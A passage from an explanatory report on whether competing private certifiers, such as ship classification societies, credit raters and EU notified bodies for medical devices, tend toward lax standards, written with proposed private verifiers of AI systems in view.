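# Competing Private Certifiers and the Risk of a Race to the Bottom on AI Safety

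## How private certification works and how competition could affect it

In private certification, a private body rather than a government inspector examines a product, firm or system and states whether it meets a standard. Several 2026 laws and bills provide for competing private verifiers of AI systems. If AI developers can choose among them, the verifiers could compete by being lenient.

A race to the bottom occurs when certifiers loosen their standards one after another to win or keep clients. According to *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023), governments that let firms pick their own auditors give them flexibility and may make compliance cheaper, but competition among auditors may lower the overall quality of audits. Private verification of AI is too new to show which effect is stronger, so most of the evidence comes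 from ships, medical devices, debt, car exhausts, kosher food and timber, which have had competing certifiers for much longer.

### Who does what

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical appliances and many other products in the United States, is an example of a certifier, a private body that inspects an object and states whether it meets a standard. According to Barnett, in *Intermediaries Revisited* (2012), UL tested almost 90,000 products in 2009 and let more than 66,000 manufacturers put its mark on some 20 billion items. Those manufacturers are the clients, who choose and pay the certifier to get its mark. Shoppers, insurers and regulators who act on the mark are relying parties. The overseer is the public or collective body that licenses certifiers, checks their work and can remove them. For workplace equipment, the overseer is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration,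 a federal agency that decides whose tests count under its rules.

Certification also depends on the standard being applied. UL has written more than 1,300 standards, but in many fields a legislature, trade association or separate standards body writes them and certifiers only apply them. Auditors check whether a stated standard is met and do not search for every possible problem. Faveri and Auld cite the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh, whose collapse in 2013 killed 1,134 workers. The inspection firm TÜV India had audited the facility against a supplier code of conduct that did not cover the building's soundness, so a stricter inspector applying that code would have had no more reason to fail it.

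In AI, the client is the developer, and the relying parties include insurers, courts, the general public and businesses that build on a model. The certifier may be an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government designates or licenses to assess the safety of AI systems or developers.

### Rulebooks, inspections and two kinds of laxity

Certifiers can compete on the standards they set or on how strictly they apply them. Vegetarian food labels compete on standards. Several organizations each have their own definition, and a producer can look for the least demanding one. Relying parties who care enough can read the definitions and compare them. Company auditors apply accounting rules they did not write, but they differ in how thoroughly they check and how often they give the client the benefit of the doubt, and outsiders can hardly see either. If a government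 imposes one standard on all AI verifiers, the verifiers can therefore no longer compete on the standard itself but can still compete on how strictly they apply it. Under the "regulatory markets" proposal, in which licensed private regulators write their own rules and firms choose among the regulators, the regulators would compete in both ways.

Either the client or the certifier can cause a lax result. Shopping is when a client chooses the certifier that gives the most favorable result, and it can happen even if every certifier is honest. Suppose three honest certifiers each have a one-in-ten chance of independently passing a certain unsafe product by mistake. A client who can ask all three and show only the best answer gets a pass 27 percent of the time, and more certifiers would raise that figure. Economists have formally modeled this for credit ratings, where an issuer could ask for ratings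 privately and publish only those it liked.

Catering occurs when a certifier loosens its own judgment to keep or win a client. It seldom requires a forged report, because a certifier can simply check less thoroughly. Barnett describes how UL sometimes lets manufacturers run their own tests and inspects them from time to time, which is stricter than taking the manufacturer's word but less strict than testing everything on site. Truste, which sold privacy seals to websites, reportedly checked what a site's policy promised but not whether the site kept the promise. A certifier that wants to please its clients can check a little less each year and defend each reduction.

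Shopping among certifiers and lax standards call for different remedies. Requiring clients to disclose every result they obtain would stop much of the shopping, but it would not help if all the certifiers had become lax.

### Why lenient certifiers might win, and why credible ones might

The optimistic prediction starts from the buyers who rely on certification. Barnett uses the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer the price of an average car, so owners of the best cars withdraw. The average quality then falls, and this repeats until only the worst cars are left. A trusted certifier can prevent this. Owners of good cars will pay for certification, but only as long as buyers believe it.

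Legal scholars call a certifier in this position a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold private parties liable for misconduct they could have disrupted by withholding their cooperation, as an auditor does by refusing to sign a company's accounts. Many later scholars relied more on reputation than on liability. They argued that a certifier serves many clients, so its reputation is worth more to it than anything one client could offer for a false certificate. A rival certifier strengthens this incentive because relying parties can turn to it instead. Barnett notes that several federal courts, including the one that decided *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* in 1990, dismissed claims that auditors had aided a client's fraud, reasoning that an auditor would not rationally stake its reputation on a single client. The exception was a case with evidence that the auditor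 actually knew of the fraud.

Barnett finds the clearest support for this prediction in markets for collectors' items such as stamps, baseball cards and comic books, where certification tracks price and quality. Studies of audits, bond ratings and the other certificates that accompany the sale of securities have found mixed results.

The pessimistic prediction is that competition will lower certifiers' standards, because the firms being certified choose and pay their certifiers. A firm that expects trouble from a strict certifier goes to a laxer one. The strict certifier then relaxes its standards a little to keep its clients, and its rivals respond by relaxing theirs. This continues unless the parties relying on the certificates begin to distrust them, which may happen only after a disaster. The best-known case for this view is Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001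 after its accounts proved fraudulent. Coffee's *Understanding Enron* (2002) treated the collapse as a "gatekeeper failure" by auditors, securities analysts and lawyers, who pledge their reputations to vouch for information that investors cannot check.

The same firm can face pressure both to protect its reputation and to please clients. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) quotes two former executives of the rating agency Moody's. Thomas McGuire called the agency's track record its "bread and butter". Mark Froeba described a deliberate turn to a "business-friendly" culture that was "less likely to assign a rating that was tougher than our competitors".

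In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy argues that the optimists are inconsistent because they accept that a company will mislead investors when the gain exceeds the cost, but assume that its banker or auditor never would. In his example, a security is worth $25, and a gatekeeper can collect a $5 fee for vouching that it is worth $50. A profit-seeking gatekeeper will lie if the future fees it expects to lose by lying have a present value below $5.

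Partnoy's other objection is that clients may need a certificate because a rule demands it, whether or not anybody believes what it states. In 2001 he found more than a hundred provisions in the federal regulations that named UL. Hundreds of legal rules likewise depended on ratings from a few recognized agencies. He calls the resulting privilege a regulatory license. He argues that UL's long success is therefore poor evidence that reputation keeps certifiers honest, though he does not claim that its labels are inaccurate. A law that makes a certificate a condition for selling an AI system, or a defense in court, would create demand for certificates even if the public stopped trusting them. The optimistic prediction relies on that trust.

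### A model of when honesty pays

A short formula makes Partnoy's comparison exact. A certifier that issues a false certificate gains an amount G at once. With probability p the falsehood comes to light, and exposure ends the business, so that the certifier loses the profit π it would have earned in every later year. A profit due next year is worth only d times as much as the same profit today, where d, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The lost years are therefore worth dπ + d²π + d³π and so on, a sum that comes to [d/(1−d)] × π. The certifier stays honest if

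G ≤ p × [d/(1−d)] × π

Let G be 12, p be 0.2 and d be 0.9, so that d/(1−d) is 9. With a yearly profit of 10, the future business is worth 90 and the expected loss from a false certificate is 0.2 × 90 = 18. This exceeds G, so honesty is more profitable. If new certifiers enter and take half the profit, the expected loss drops to 9, and the same certifier does better by selling the false certificate. Selling it becomes more profitable once yearly profit falls below about 6.7, a drop of a third. If better detection raises p from 0.2 to 0.3, the expected loss at the halved profit rises to 13.5, and honesty is again more profitable.

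G, the gain from giving way, can also be the profit from keeping a client rather than a bribe. If a client brings in a profit of 1.2 a year and threatens to leave for good if refused, keeping that client is worth 12 at a discount factor of 0.9. A monopolist can ignore the threat because the client has nowhere else to go. Competition can therefore affect both sides of the inequality, by raising G and by reducing the profit that dishonesty puts at risk.

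Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, derives a condition of the same form from a complete market. Products range in quality from 0 to 1, buyers pay the quality they expect, and only the producer knows the truth before the sale. A certifier charges a fee f for an inspection that costs it c. Producers with a quality above 2f buy a certificate, and the rest sell uncertified at the average of what remains, which is f. A producer with a poor product would thus pay up to 1 − f for a false top grade, since with the grade the product sells for 1 and without it for f. Buyers always discover a false grade after the purchase, so the chance of exposure is 1. If the whole bribe reaches the certifier, honesty pays when

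1 − f ≤ [d/(1−d)] × (1 − 2f) × (f − c)

where the last two factors are the number of honest certificates per period and the profit on each. With costless inspections, a monopolist earns most at a fee of 0.25, and the condition then requires a discount factor of at least 0.857. If two certifiers split the same customers at the same fee, each must have a discount factor of at least 0.923. Strausz concludes that honest certification has economies of scale even though inspection has none. In his model price competition ends with a single certifier, because nobody can undercut the lowest fee at which buyers still find honesty believable.

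The effect of competition also depends on the new certifier's reputation. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2022), in *Credit rating and competition*, find that two rating agencies are more likely to inflate ratings than a monopolist, and that entry lowers welfare if the entrant has a low reputation and raises it if the entrant has a high one. This is a concern for AI, where established audit firms now work alongside specialist start-ups that do not yet have much reputation to lose (Langenbucher, 2026, *AI Gatekeepers*).

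### What the model leaves out

Exposure seldom puts a certifier out of business, because relying parties know how to read its certificates, clients know how to supply its paperwork, and nobody knows whether an untried rival would be better. Barnett argues that an established certifier can therefore reduce its effort to the point where users would begin to prefer leaving. If exposure costs the certifier half its future profit instead of all of it, the right side in the worked example falls from 18 to 9, and honesty is no longer the more profitable choice, even without a competitor. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, did collapse after the scandal, but Barnett found that no new firm joined the small group auditing large public companies in the following decade.

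Barriers to entry protect the profits (Barnett's "rent cushion") that give certifiers a reason to be honest, but they also protect careless certifiers. Barnett still expects many certifiers to do worse than a few, because users find it laborious to compare many certificates and the certifiers' profits shrink.

The formula also treats π as given, but a certifier's profit depends on its reputation. In Bouvard and Levy's model, sellers with good products want an accurate certifier. Sellers with bad products want one accurate enough to impress buyers but careless enough to approve some bad products. The certifier earns most with a middling reputation, and one already known for great accuracy has an incentive to become less accurate.

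When a second certifier enters, the effect on accuracy depends on how many certificates a seller can hold. If the limit is one, good sellers go to the more accurate certifier and bad sellers have to follow, since a certificate that no good seller carries is worthless. Competition then restrains a certifier that would otherwise have lowered its accuracy to attract bad sellers. If sellers can hold several certificates and an extra one is cheap, they get both. The certifiers then share clients instead of competing for them, and each has reason to be less accurate than a monopolist, because the other's inspection already deters bad sellers. The other conditions in Bouvard and Levy's model favor honest certification: clients pay a fixed fee in advance, buyers eventually learn the truth, and no law requires a certificate.

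The assumption that the truth comes out is a strong one. Partnoy notes that investors can rarely verify a security's quality even after buying it, because its price moves for many other reasons. Safety certificates for AI may be even harder to judge afterwards. A dangerous system can go years without causing the harm the certificate was about, which lowers p. So does the certifier's ability to claim an honest mistake when harm does occur.

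People within a firm can also have different discount factors. Partnoy notes that employees on annual bonuses have reasons to take this year's profit and leave the damage to their successors. In the example, with profit still at 10, honest certification fails once d falls below 0.857, so modest impatience in the person who signs the certificate is enough to make it fail.

The formula also leaves out courts and overseers. Suppose an exposed certifier must also pay a penalty of 15. At the reduced profit of 5, the expected loss becomes 0.2 × (45 + 15) = 12, just enough to keep it honest. The formula omits side business too, and scholars disagree about the remedy. After Enron, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling various consulting services to the companies they audit, so that consulting fees could not buy a friendly audit. Strausz argues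 that the ban also takes away income that an honest auditor would be afraid to lose. In the formula, consulting work raises both G and π. The case for a ban is strongest where one client supplies much of the work and exposure is unlikely.

### Six questions for every case

The models disagree about competition mostly because they make different assumptions about the facts of a market. Six questions bring those facts out.

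1. Who chooses the certifier? If an overseer or a lottery assigns certifiers, clients cannot shop, and a threat to take the business elsewhere is empty.

2. Who pays? Payment by the client is the obvious suspect, but it has defenders. Stahl and Strausz (2010), in *Who Should Pay for Certification?*, argue that sellers should be the ones to buy certification, because a seller's decision to seek it is informative to buyers, whereas buyers use it only as an inspection. Their argument is about what a certificate conveys, and leaves open how to stop the payer from leaning on the inspector.

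3. How easily do clients switch? Easy switching helps a good client leave a certifier whose name has become worthless, and helps a bad client leave one that asks hard questions. A transfer rule, which sets out what must happen before a client can move from one certifier to another, can slow the second kind of departure, for instance by making the new certifier look at the defects that the old one found.

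4. How do errors come to light? Sinkings and defaults expose some false certificates, at a high price. A re-check, meaning a second inspection of the same object by someone independent of the first certifier, can expose them earlier and is the most direct way to raise p.

5. What does a failed certifier lose? It may lose clients, its license or money in court, and the law often limits the last. Langenbucher notes that neither the United States nor Germany adopted strict liability of auditors toward investors, that is, liability without proof of fault, even after Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. Germany did raise what an auditor can owe to the company that hired it.

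6. Can relying parties tell strict certifiers from lax ones? If they cannot, Akerlof's problem reappears one level up: careless certifiers pass for careful ones, and careful ones get nothing for the extra expense. A common answer is accreditation, in which a further body certifies the certifiers. Barnett observes that the accreditor then raises the same doubt, and that only cost puts an end to the ladder.

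## Ship classification societies

Private certifiers have competed to certify ships since 1799. A classification society writes rules for building and maintaining ships, inspects ships, and certifies those that comply as "in class". More than 50 organizations say they do this work. Twelve of them belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose standards cover more than 90 percent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

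### What a society does for the owner and for the state

In *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described how the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a not-for-profit society, inspects ships. ABS works in five-year cycles, with an annual survey, an intermediate survey halfway through and a special survey once per cycle. In the special survey, ABS surveyors examine the inside of the tanks for corrosion and fatigue and measure the remaining thickness of the steel with ultrasound. ABS then tells the owner what to repair, and the ship keeps its class if the surveyor accepts the repairs.

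A shipowner can hardly trade without a classification certificate. Insurers require one because they cannot inspect every ship themselves. Flag states, the countries whose flags ships fly, require one for registration. Some ports also ask for one, and an oil company considering a tanker for hire may weigh its class along with its age and flag.

The society usually works for the flag state as well. International conventions on safety, loading and pollution require ships to carry further certificates, and many flag states delegate the inspections for these to the same societies. The surveyor typically does both inspections on one visit, and the owner pays. Canada proposed such a delegation in the 1990s because it needed the resources for inspecting foreign ships in its own ports. Brooks (1995), in *The Privatization of Ship Safety*, called the delegation the privatization of a public duty.

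A shipowner therefore chooses which classification society inspects the ship on the government's behalf, from those the flag state has approved. An owner who dislikes the flag state's requirements can also register the ship in another country.

### The rival registers, 1799 to 1834

The parties who relied on ship ratings were the first to pay for them. Lloyd's Register began in Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London. Subscriptions to its annual Register Book, started in 1764, paid for surveyors who rated the condition of ships. Insurers, known as underwriters, ran the book, which was called the Green Book after its cover.

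Shipowners had reasons to dislike the underwriters' register. According to the archive catalogue AIM25, the inspectors were not necessarily experts and had no clearly defined standards. By custom, a ship could hold the top class only for a limited time, however well its owner maintained it. In 1797 the underwriters adopted a method that gave London-built ships a higher class. This caused much dissatisfaction, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping*. In 1799 the owners brought out their own register, the Red Book.

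For 35 years, shipowners published their own register of ship ratings in competition with the one run by the people who relied on those ratings. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *19th century Register Books*, the rivalry nearly bankrupted both registers, and they merged in 1834 on the advice of a committee of inquiry. The new society, Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, had a general committee to standardize the rules.

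This episode fits Strausz's prediction that certification tends toward a single certifier better than it fits a race to the bottom. The surviving accounts describe financial trouble and unfair ratings, but they don't mention ratings being loosened to attract ships. The owners' complaint was also reasonable, since a fixed age limit penalizes anyone who looks after an old ship. The arrangement that worries critics today, in which owners choose and pay one of several societies, came later.

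### Class hopping

Class hopping means switching to another society to avoid repairs or closer scrutiny. Suppose a surveyor requires $2 million of steel replacement on a 22-year-old tanker with perhaps three years of trading left. If another society would accept $500,000 of work, the owner saves $1.5 million on repairs by switching, far more than either society earns in fees.

Port inspections give owners a further motive to change flag or society. Under port state control, a country boards foreign ships in its ports and detains those with serious defects until the owner fixes them. Inspectors cannot board every ship, so they choose partly by flag and society. If a ship's combination makes inspection more likely, its owner can lower the chance by changing one or both.

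Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, tested this on six years of inspection data covering 7,500 vessels. They used a bivariate probit model, which estimates two yes-or-no outcomes together. In simplified form, each ship has two hidden scores:

flag score = a·x + u

class score = b·x + v

Here x is the recorded information about the ship, such as its condition and past changes, a and b are the weights to be estimated, and u and v are the factors missing from the data. A ship changes flag when its flag score exceeds zero, and it changes society when its class score exceeds zero. The model allows u and v to be correlated, because an owner's unrecorded reasons for leaving a flag may also be reasons for leaving a society. Cariou and Wolff found that ships in relatively poor condition were more likely to change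 flag and society, and that ships with earlier changes were more likely to change again.

So poor ships do change societies more often, but this does not show that they move to laxer ones. A bad ship may change society because a new owner buys it or because its old society expels it. The Italian society RINA withdrew class from 22 ships in the first three months of 2000, according to MarineLink's *RINA Strikes 22 Ships From Register* (2000). Any of those ships that kept trading in class had to find another society, and each would look like a class hopper in the data even though it moved because RINA had become stricter.

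### The *Erika*

RINA's purge followed the loss of the *Erika*, a tanker built in Japan in 1975. By 1999 it had sailed under eight names and three flags, and four societies, all IACS members, had classed it. The trade press took this history as proof that changing societies was too easy, as in Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake*. *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, by CPEM, the French commission that investigates accidents at sea, gives details that complicate that reading.

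The French society Bureau Veritas classed the ship from 1993. In April 1997 its surveyors found the No. 2 side ballast tanks, which hold seawater to steady a ship, in unacceptable condition. Structural steel there had lost 10 to 19 percent of its thickness.

In February 1998 RINA surveyed the ship for two days to consider taking over its classification. The deck plating had lost between 18 and 68 percent of its thickness and had holes in places. The surveyor could enter only one No. 2 ballast tank, which had cracked frames and ladders so corroded that inspection was difficult. RINA declined to class the ship without major repairs, and the ship's manager dropped the transfer plan that March. Up to this point, RINA had been no more lenient than the ship's existing classification society.

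The *Erika*'s five-yearly special survey fell due in June. Bureau Veritas extended the ship's class by a few days so that it could sail empty to a repair yard in Montenegro. On 24 June, while the ship was in the yard, the owners moved it to RINA. Under IACS's existing Transfer of Class Agreement, a new society had to accept the old one's outstanding recommendations and report back to it. RINA carried out the full special survey by 15 August and gave the ship its highest class. A contractor measured the steel at about 7,000 points, which CPEM thought too few for a ship of that size. The deck had lost 14 to 16 percent of its thickness on average, and some of the upper frames in the No. 2 tanks had lost up to 27 percent.

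The owners therefore did not escape a survey by changing classification societies, and RINA had seen the ship at its worst only months before. The transfer agreement was meant to stop a new society from taking on a ship without knowing its defects. It helped little when the new society knew the defects and judged the repairs sufficient. In November 1999, seventeen months after the transfer, an inspector for Exxon also found that some of the drawings required by the transfer procedure were missing.

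That same month RINA's surveyors entered the ballast tanks in Sicily. They saw that steel supporting the deck had thinned but did not measure it, and gave the owners until January 2000 to do so. According to The Motorship's *Erika loss raises questions*, RINA also restored the ship's full permitted load, which it had earlier reduced at the owner's request to meet access restrictions. A contractor who boarded in Spain lacked equipment and postponed the measurements. The *Erika* loaded 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil at Dunkirk and broke in two in heavy weather off Brittany on 12 December. Rescuers saved the whole crew, but the oil fouled several hundred kilometers of coast.

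Port authorities boarded the ship at least once a year, and oil companies inspected it seven times in its last year. None of these inspectors examined the structure of the ballast tanks, largely because the ship was handling cargo when they came. In May 1999, an officially "extended" port inspection in Sardinia covered only the ship's certificates. It found no deficiencies, which canceled the priority that Norwegian inspectors had requested after finding hull corrosion a year earlier. CPEM concluded that only the crew and the societies knew of the structural problem, and added that the economics of running such ships limit what societies can do. This seems to be a tactful reference to owners' ability to switch societies.

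According to ITIC's *Erika* (2024), an account by an insurer of shipping professionals, court-appointed experts found corrosion well beyond what any classification society should accept, and thought RINA should have been able to detect it in 1999. French courts, up to the Court of Cassation, held RINA liable for negligent certification. The damage was roughly €500 million, and RINA paid the civil claimants €35.8 million.

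RINA's purge is probably better evidence of laxity than the *Erika*'s change of society. Its internal checks found 22 ships, totaling 394,100 gross tons, whose owners were unwilling or unable to meet a high enough standard. Unless all 22 had deteriorated at once, RINA had been tolerating some of them.

### The *Prestige*

ABS classed the tanker *Prestige* from its launch in 1976 until it sank off Spain in November 2002, so class hopping did not contribute to the loss. Competition between societies may still have mattered, because of what happened to the reforms ABS proposed after the *Erika* sank.

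In February 2000 ABS called on the leading societies to adopt several changes, which its press release described as needed immediately. They included annual internal inspections of every ballast tank on ships over 15 years old and the presence of two surveyors at intermediate and special surveys. ABS also wanted older ships to undergo a structural fatigue assessment of the kind its own computer program, SafeHull, performed.

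The other societies adopted the ballast tank rule only for tanks next to heated cargo. The two-surveyor rule took effect on 1 July 2001, six weeks after the *Prestige*'s last special survey, during which no more than one surveyor had been present at a time. The fatigue proposal failed. ABS introduced none of the proposals on its own.

The judges did not explore why. There may have been technical reasons to prefer uniform rules, but a society that alone demanded fatigue analysis would also have given every owner of an old tanker a reason to leave. If that commercial risk was the reason, competition kept standards from rising even though no society had lowered any. Such an effect is hard to detect because no standard falls.

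Spain sued ABS in New York for more than $1 billion (*Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping*, S.D.N.Y. 2010). The trial court ruled that ABS owed Spain no duty, even if it had been reckless. The Second Circuit did not decide whether ABS owed a duty and dismissed the case because Spain lacked evidence of recklessness. Spain had already conceded that ordinary negligence would not be enough.

The judges rejected Spain's evidence of recklessness item by item. The bulkhead that Spain blamed belonged to a tank that could hold either cargo or ballast, so the proposed rule on ballast tanks would not have covered it. ABS's SafeHull studies of two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the *Prestige* proved little about it, because fatigue also depends on a ship's cargoes and routes. A fax in which the captain allegedly warned of grave defects had gone to a subsidiary of ABS, and Spain could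 not show that it reached ABS itself. ABS also announced a review of its records on 900 ships more than 20 years old but never carried it out in any meaningful way, and the judges did not consider this reckless.

No classification society at the time used software like SafeHull when surveying existing ships, and the judges counted this strongly in ABS's favor. Under that reasoning, omitting a check is hard to call reckless if every competitor omits it too, so certifiers in any market have little legal reason to be the first to add one.

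French law made a classification society pay for negligence, while the American suit ended with ABS owing Spain nothing. The immunity for certifiers in the FRONTIER Act, one of the measures on AI verifiers, raises the same question of what a certifier owes outsiders.

### Common rules, EU law and a competition case

Societies responded to the pressure to undercut one another partly by agreeing on rules. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) traces its origins to a 1930 convention on ship loading, which recommended that societies make their standards as uniform as possible. Since 2006 its members have applied common structural rules to new tankers and bulk carriers, so that a society cannot win a shipyard's order by allowing thinner steel. Each society still decides how strictly its surveyors apply the rules.

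After the *Erika* sank, the European Union made the transfer rule legally binding in a 2001 directive, and later kept it in Regulation 391/2009. Under that regulation, the European Commission recognizes the societies that may certify ships for member states, assesses them regularly, and can fine them or withdraw recognition. (For medical devices, national authorities designate and supervise the certifiers.) When a ship moves between recognized societies, the old society must hand over its full history, including overdue surveys and unmet conditions. The new society may issue certificates only after the owner has completed those surveys and met those conditions as the old society specified.

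An owner can no longer escape an overdue repair by moving between recognized societies, but can still switch in the hope of more lenient surveys later. The power to fine societies matters because it is hard to withdraw recognition from a large one. In 2025, European port inspectors boarded 5,504 ships certified by the Norwegian-based society DNV, and all of their owners would need a new certifier if DNV lost its recognition.

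Also in 2009, the Commission closed a competition case against IACS. The Commission was concerned that IACS might be shutting out rival societies by denying them membership, participation in its technical working groups, and access to the background documents to its standards. IACS promised objective membership criteria and wider access, and the Commission made those promises binding without finding that IACS had broken the law.

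Agreeing on a minimum standard can stop certifiers from undercutting one another, but it also lets incumbents exclude newcomers and decide together how slowly the minimum rises, as they did with the ABS proposals. The EU responded with a regulation requiring certifiers to cooperate, and it also opened up the organization through which they do so.

### What port inspections reveal

Insurers and others who rely on classification societies cannot tell from common rules which society applies them carefully. They need a second check, which port state control provides. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), the maritime authorities of Canada and most of coastal Europe share inspection results. The Paris MoU ranks flags, and Laursen (2012) reported in *Flag and Class*, under the label "name and shame", that it also publishes the performance of societies.

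Inspection seems to improve ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, looked at 874 repeated inspections and found 63 percent fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. Part of the drop may come from ships in unusually bad condition returning to normal.

According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors made 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 688 of them, or 4.18 percent, up from 2.94 percent in 2020. A society's score counts only detentions in which the inspector found a serious defect that the society was responsible for. These occurred in 0.43 percent of inspections in 2025. The table gives selected three-year figures from the Paris MoU and the rates calculated from them.

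| Society | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions linked to the society | Rate | Performance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Bureau of Shipping | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| Lloyd's Register | 11,729 | 25 | 0.21% | High |
| Bureau Veritas | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | High |
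| Russian Maritime Register of Shipping | 146 | 0 | 0% | High |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.14% | Medium |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.60% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.03% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.66% | Low |
| "Other" (the list's catch-all category) | 342 | 35 | 10.23% | Low |

The levels come from a formula. With N inspections and an acceptable detention rate p, which is 2 percent for societies, the expected number of detentions is N × p. The limits of the medium band lie on either side of it:

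N × p ± [0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × p × (1 − p))]

The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent certainty. With 539 inspections, the International Naval Surveys Bureau would be expected to have 10.8 detentions, with limits of about 5 and 17. It had 14, which puts it in the medium band.

A yardstick of 2 percent is lenient when the average is 0.43 percent. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai's rate is about six times that of ABS, yet both are ranked high. The Paris MoU reports that inspectors attributed more serious defects to certain societies in 2025 and calls this a measurable decline in their quality, but the ranking hardly changed. A new method is due in July 2027.

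### Lax societies or worse ships

The Bulgarian Register's rate is about 28 times DNV's. The gap could be due to careless surveyors or to older and poorer ships. In 2025 inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8 percent of inspections and gas carriers in 1.4 percent. The difference between flags was larger, with 28.2 percent for Tanzania and 1.6 percent for Denmark. Cariou and colleagues found that a ship's age, type and flag predict its deficiencies. A small society whose clients are mostly old cargo ships under poorly performing flags would have a bad record even if its surveyors were as good as DNV's.

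Counting only defects for which a society is responsible removes some of this distortion, because a crew's dirty engine room no longer counts against the certifier. Someone still has to decide who was responsible, and inspectors differ. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) found that the likelihood of finding a deficiency or detaining a ship differed significantly between member states, and that the results were linked to the make-up of the inspection team.

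Small samples make the rankings even harder to interpret. Intermaritime Certification Services ranks as high based on 78 inspections with no linked detentions. A society with a true detention rate of 2 percent would have no linked detentions in 78 inspections about one time in five.

The most serious limitation is that port inspectors may not see inside a ship's tanks, where a society does its most important work. The *Erika*'s port inspections did not include its tanks. According to the law firm Hesketh Henry, four of the eight ships in the *Erika*'s series suffered serious deck failures from corrosion, under different societies, flags and owners. This suggests that several certifiers missed or tolerated the same weakness, and ranking societies against one another cannot reveal a failing they share.

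A fairer test would compare ships of the same age, type and flag across societies, or follow ships that change society and compare them with similar ships that stay. The second method has a weakness, because ships often change society around the time of a sale or a stay in a repair yard, either of which can alter their condition. The published figures are good enough for a port deciding which ship to board, since a ship in poor condition matters whoever is at fault. They are much weaker grounds for punishing a society for laxity, unless the gap is extreme and persists among comparable ships.

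### Sanctioned tankers since 2022

The tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions, often called the shadow fleet, have recently tested these safeguards. CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* (2025) describes sanctioned tankers crossing European waters under false flags, among them the *Boracay*, which was broadcasting the flag of Benin when the French navy detained it. A fraudulent website had been offering registrations in Benin's name.

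Some owners turned to Russia's own flag, but this became less appealing after the United States seized a Russian-flagged tanker. Only two shadow tankers switched to it between January and late March 2026, according to Lloyd's List's *Russia flag switch loses appeal for shadow fleet operators* (2026). Vlasyuk and Hilgenstock (2026) report in *Implications of Reflagging of Shadow Tankers to Russia* that the number of Russian-flagged shadow tankers has since risen considerably, and that tankers without a valid flag have largely disappeared. They attribute the change to diplomatic pressure on other registries and more frequent boardings of stateless ships. Coastal states also lose a legal ground for boarding a tanker when it flies the Russian flag.

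These counts concern flags and do not show how many of the tankers also changed society. The choices of flag and society are connected because a flag state decides whose certificates it accepts. The IACS transfer agreement does not cover moves to societies outside IACS, including the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, whose membership IACS ended in March 2022.

Port inspections offer little help because they miss tankers that pass through European waters without calling at a port. The Paris MoU warns of such ships and of fraudulent certificates. Its inspectors boarded Russian-flagged ships 83 times between 2023 and 2025, but only four times in 2025. The Russian Register does not appear in the 2025 table of societies with ten or more inspections, though its clean three-year record still places it in the top level of the ranking. The ranking covers only societies with at least 60 inspections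 in three years. If the ships the Russian Register certifies avoid ports where inspectors work, it will drop off the list without its certificates for those ships ever having counted against it.

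## EU notified bodies for medical devices

In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies decide whether breast implants, pacemakers and artificial hips may go on sale. They compete for manufacturers' business much as classification societies compete for shipowners', but their mistakes are harder to catch. A port inspector can board a ship and find rust that its classification society overlooked. Implants are not routinely removed for inspection, so most certification errors are discovered when the devices fail inside patients.

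### How a device gets its CE mark

A manufacturer puts the CE mark on a product to declare that it meets EU law. The mark appears on toasters, fireworks and toys as well as implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* traces the system to a 1980s legislative program meant to help goods move freely between member states. EU law sets essential requirements in general terms, and European standards organizations write detailed technical standards. Authorities presume that a product built to those standards also meets the law.

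Manufacturers can mark low-risk products themselves, but riskier ones need an assessment by a notified body. National authorities designate these bodies and notify the European Commission, hence the name. Most are private companies and a few are public bodies. The EU has since extended the model to some AI systems.

Under the Medical Devices Directive of 1993, which Regulation 2017/745 later replaced, the notified body assessing an implant inspected the manufacturer's quality system, meaning the procedures by which a factory controls what it makes, and examined the device's design file. A manufacturer that passed could sell the device in every member state. After certification, the notified body monitored the factory to check that the quality system still worked.

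*Medical Implants* (2012), a submission to a British parliamentary committee by the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine and the BMJ, criticized the law for letting notified bodies decide how much clinical data to require. According to *From embodiment to evidence*, a study of patients with failed metal hips, the manufacturer compiles the evidence, pays the notified body and does not have to publish what it submits. The manufacturer can also avoid much of the scrutiny by claiming that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

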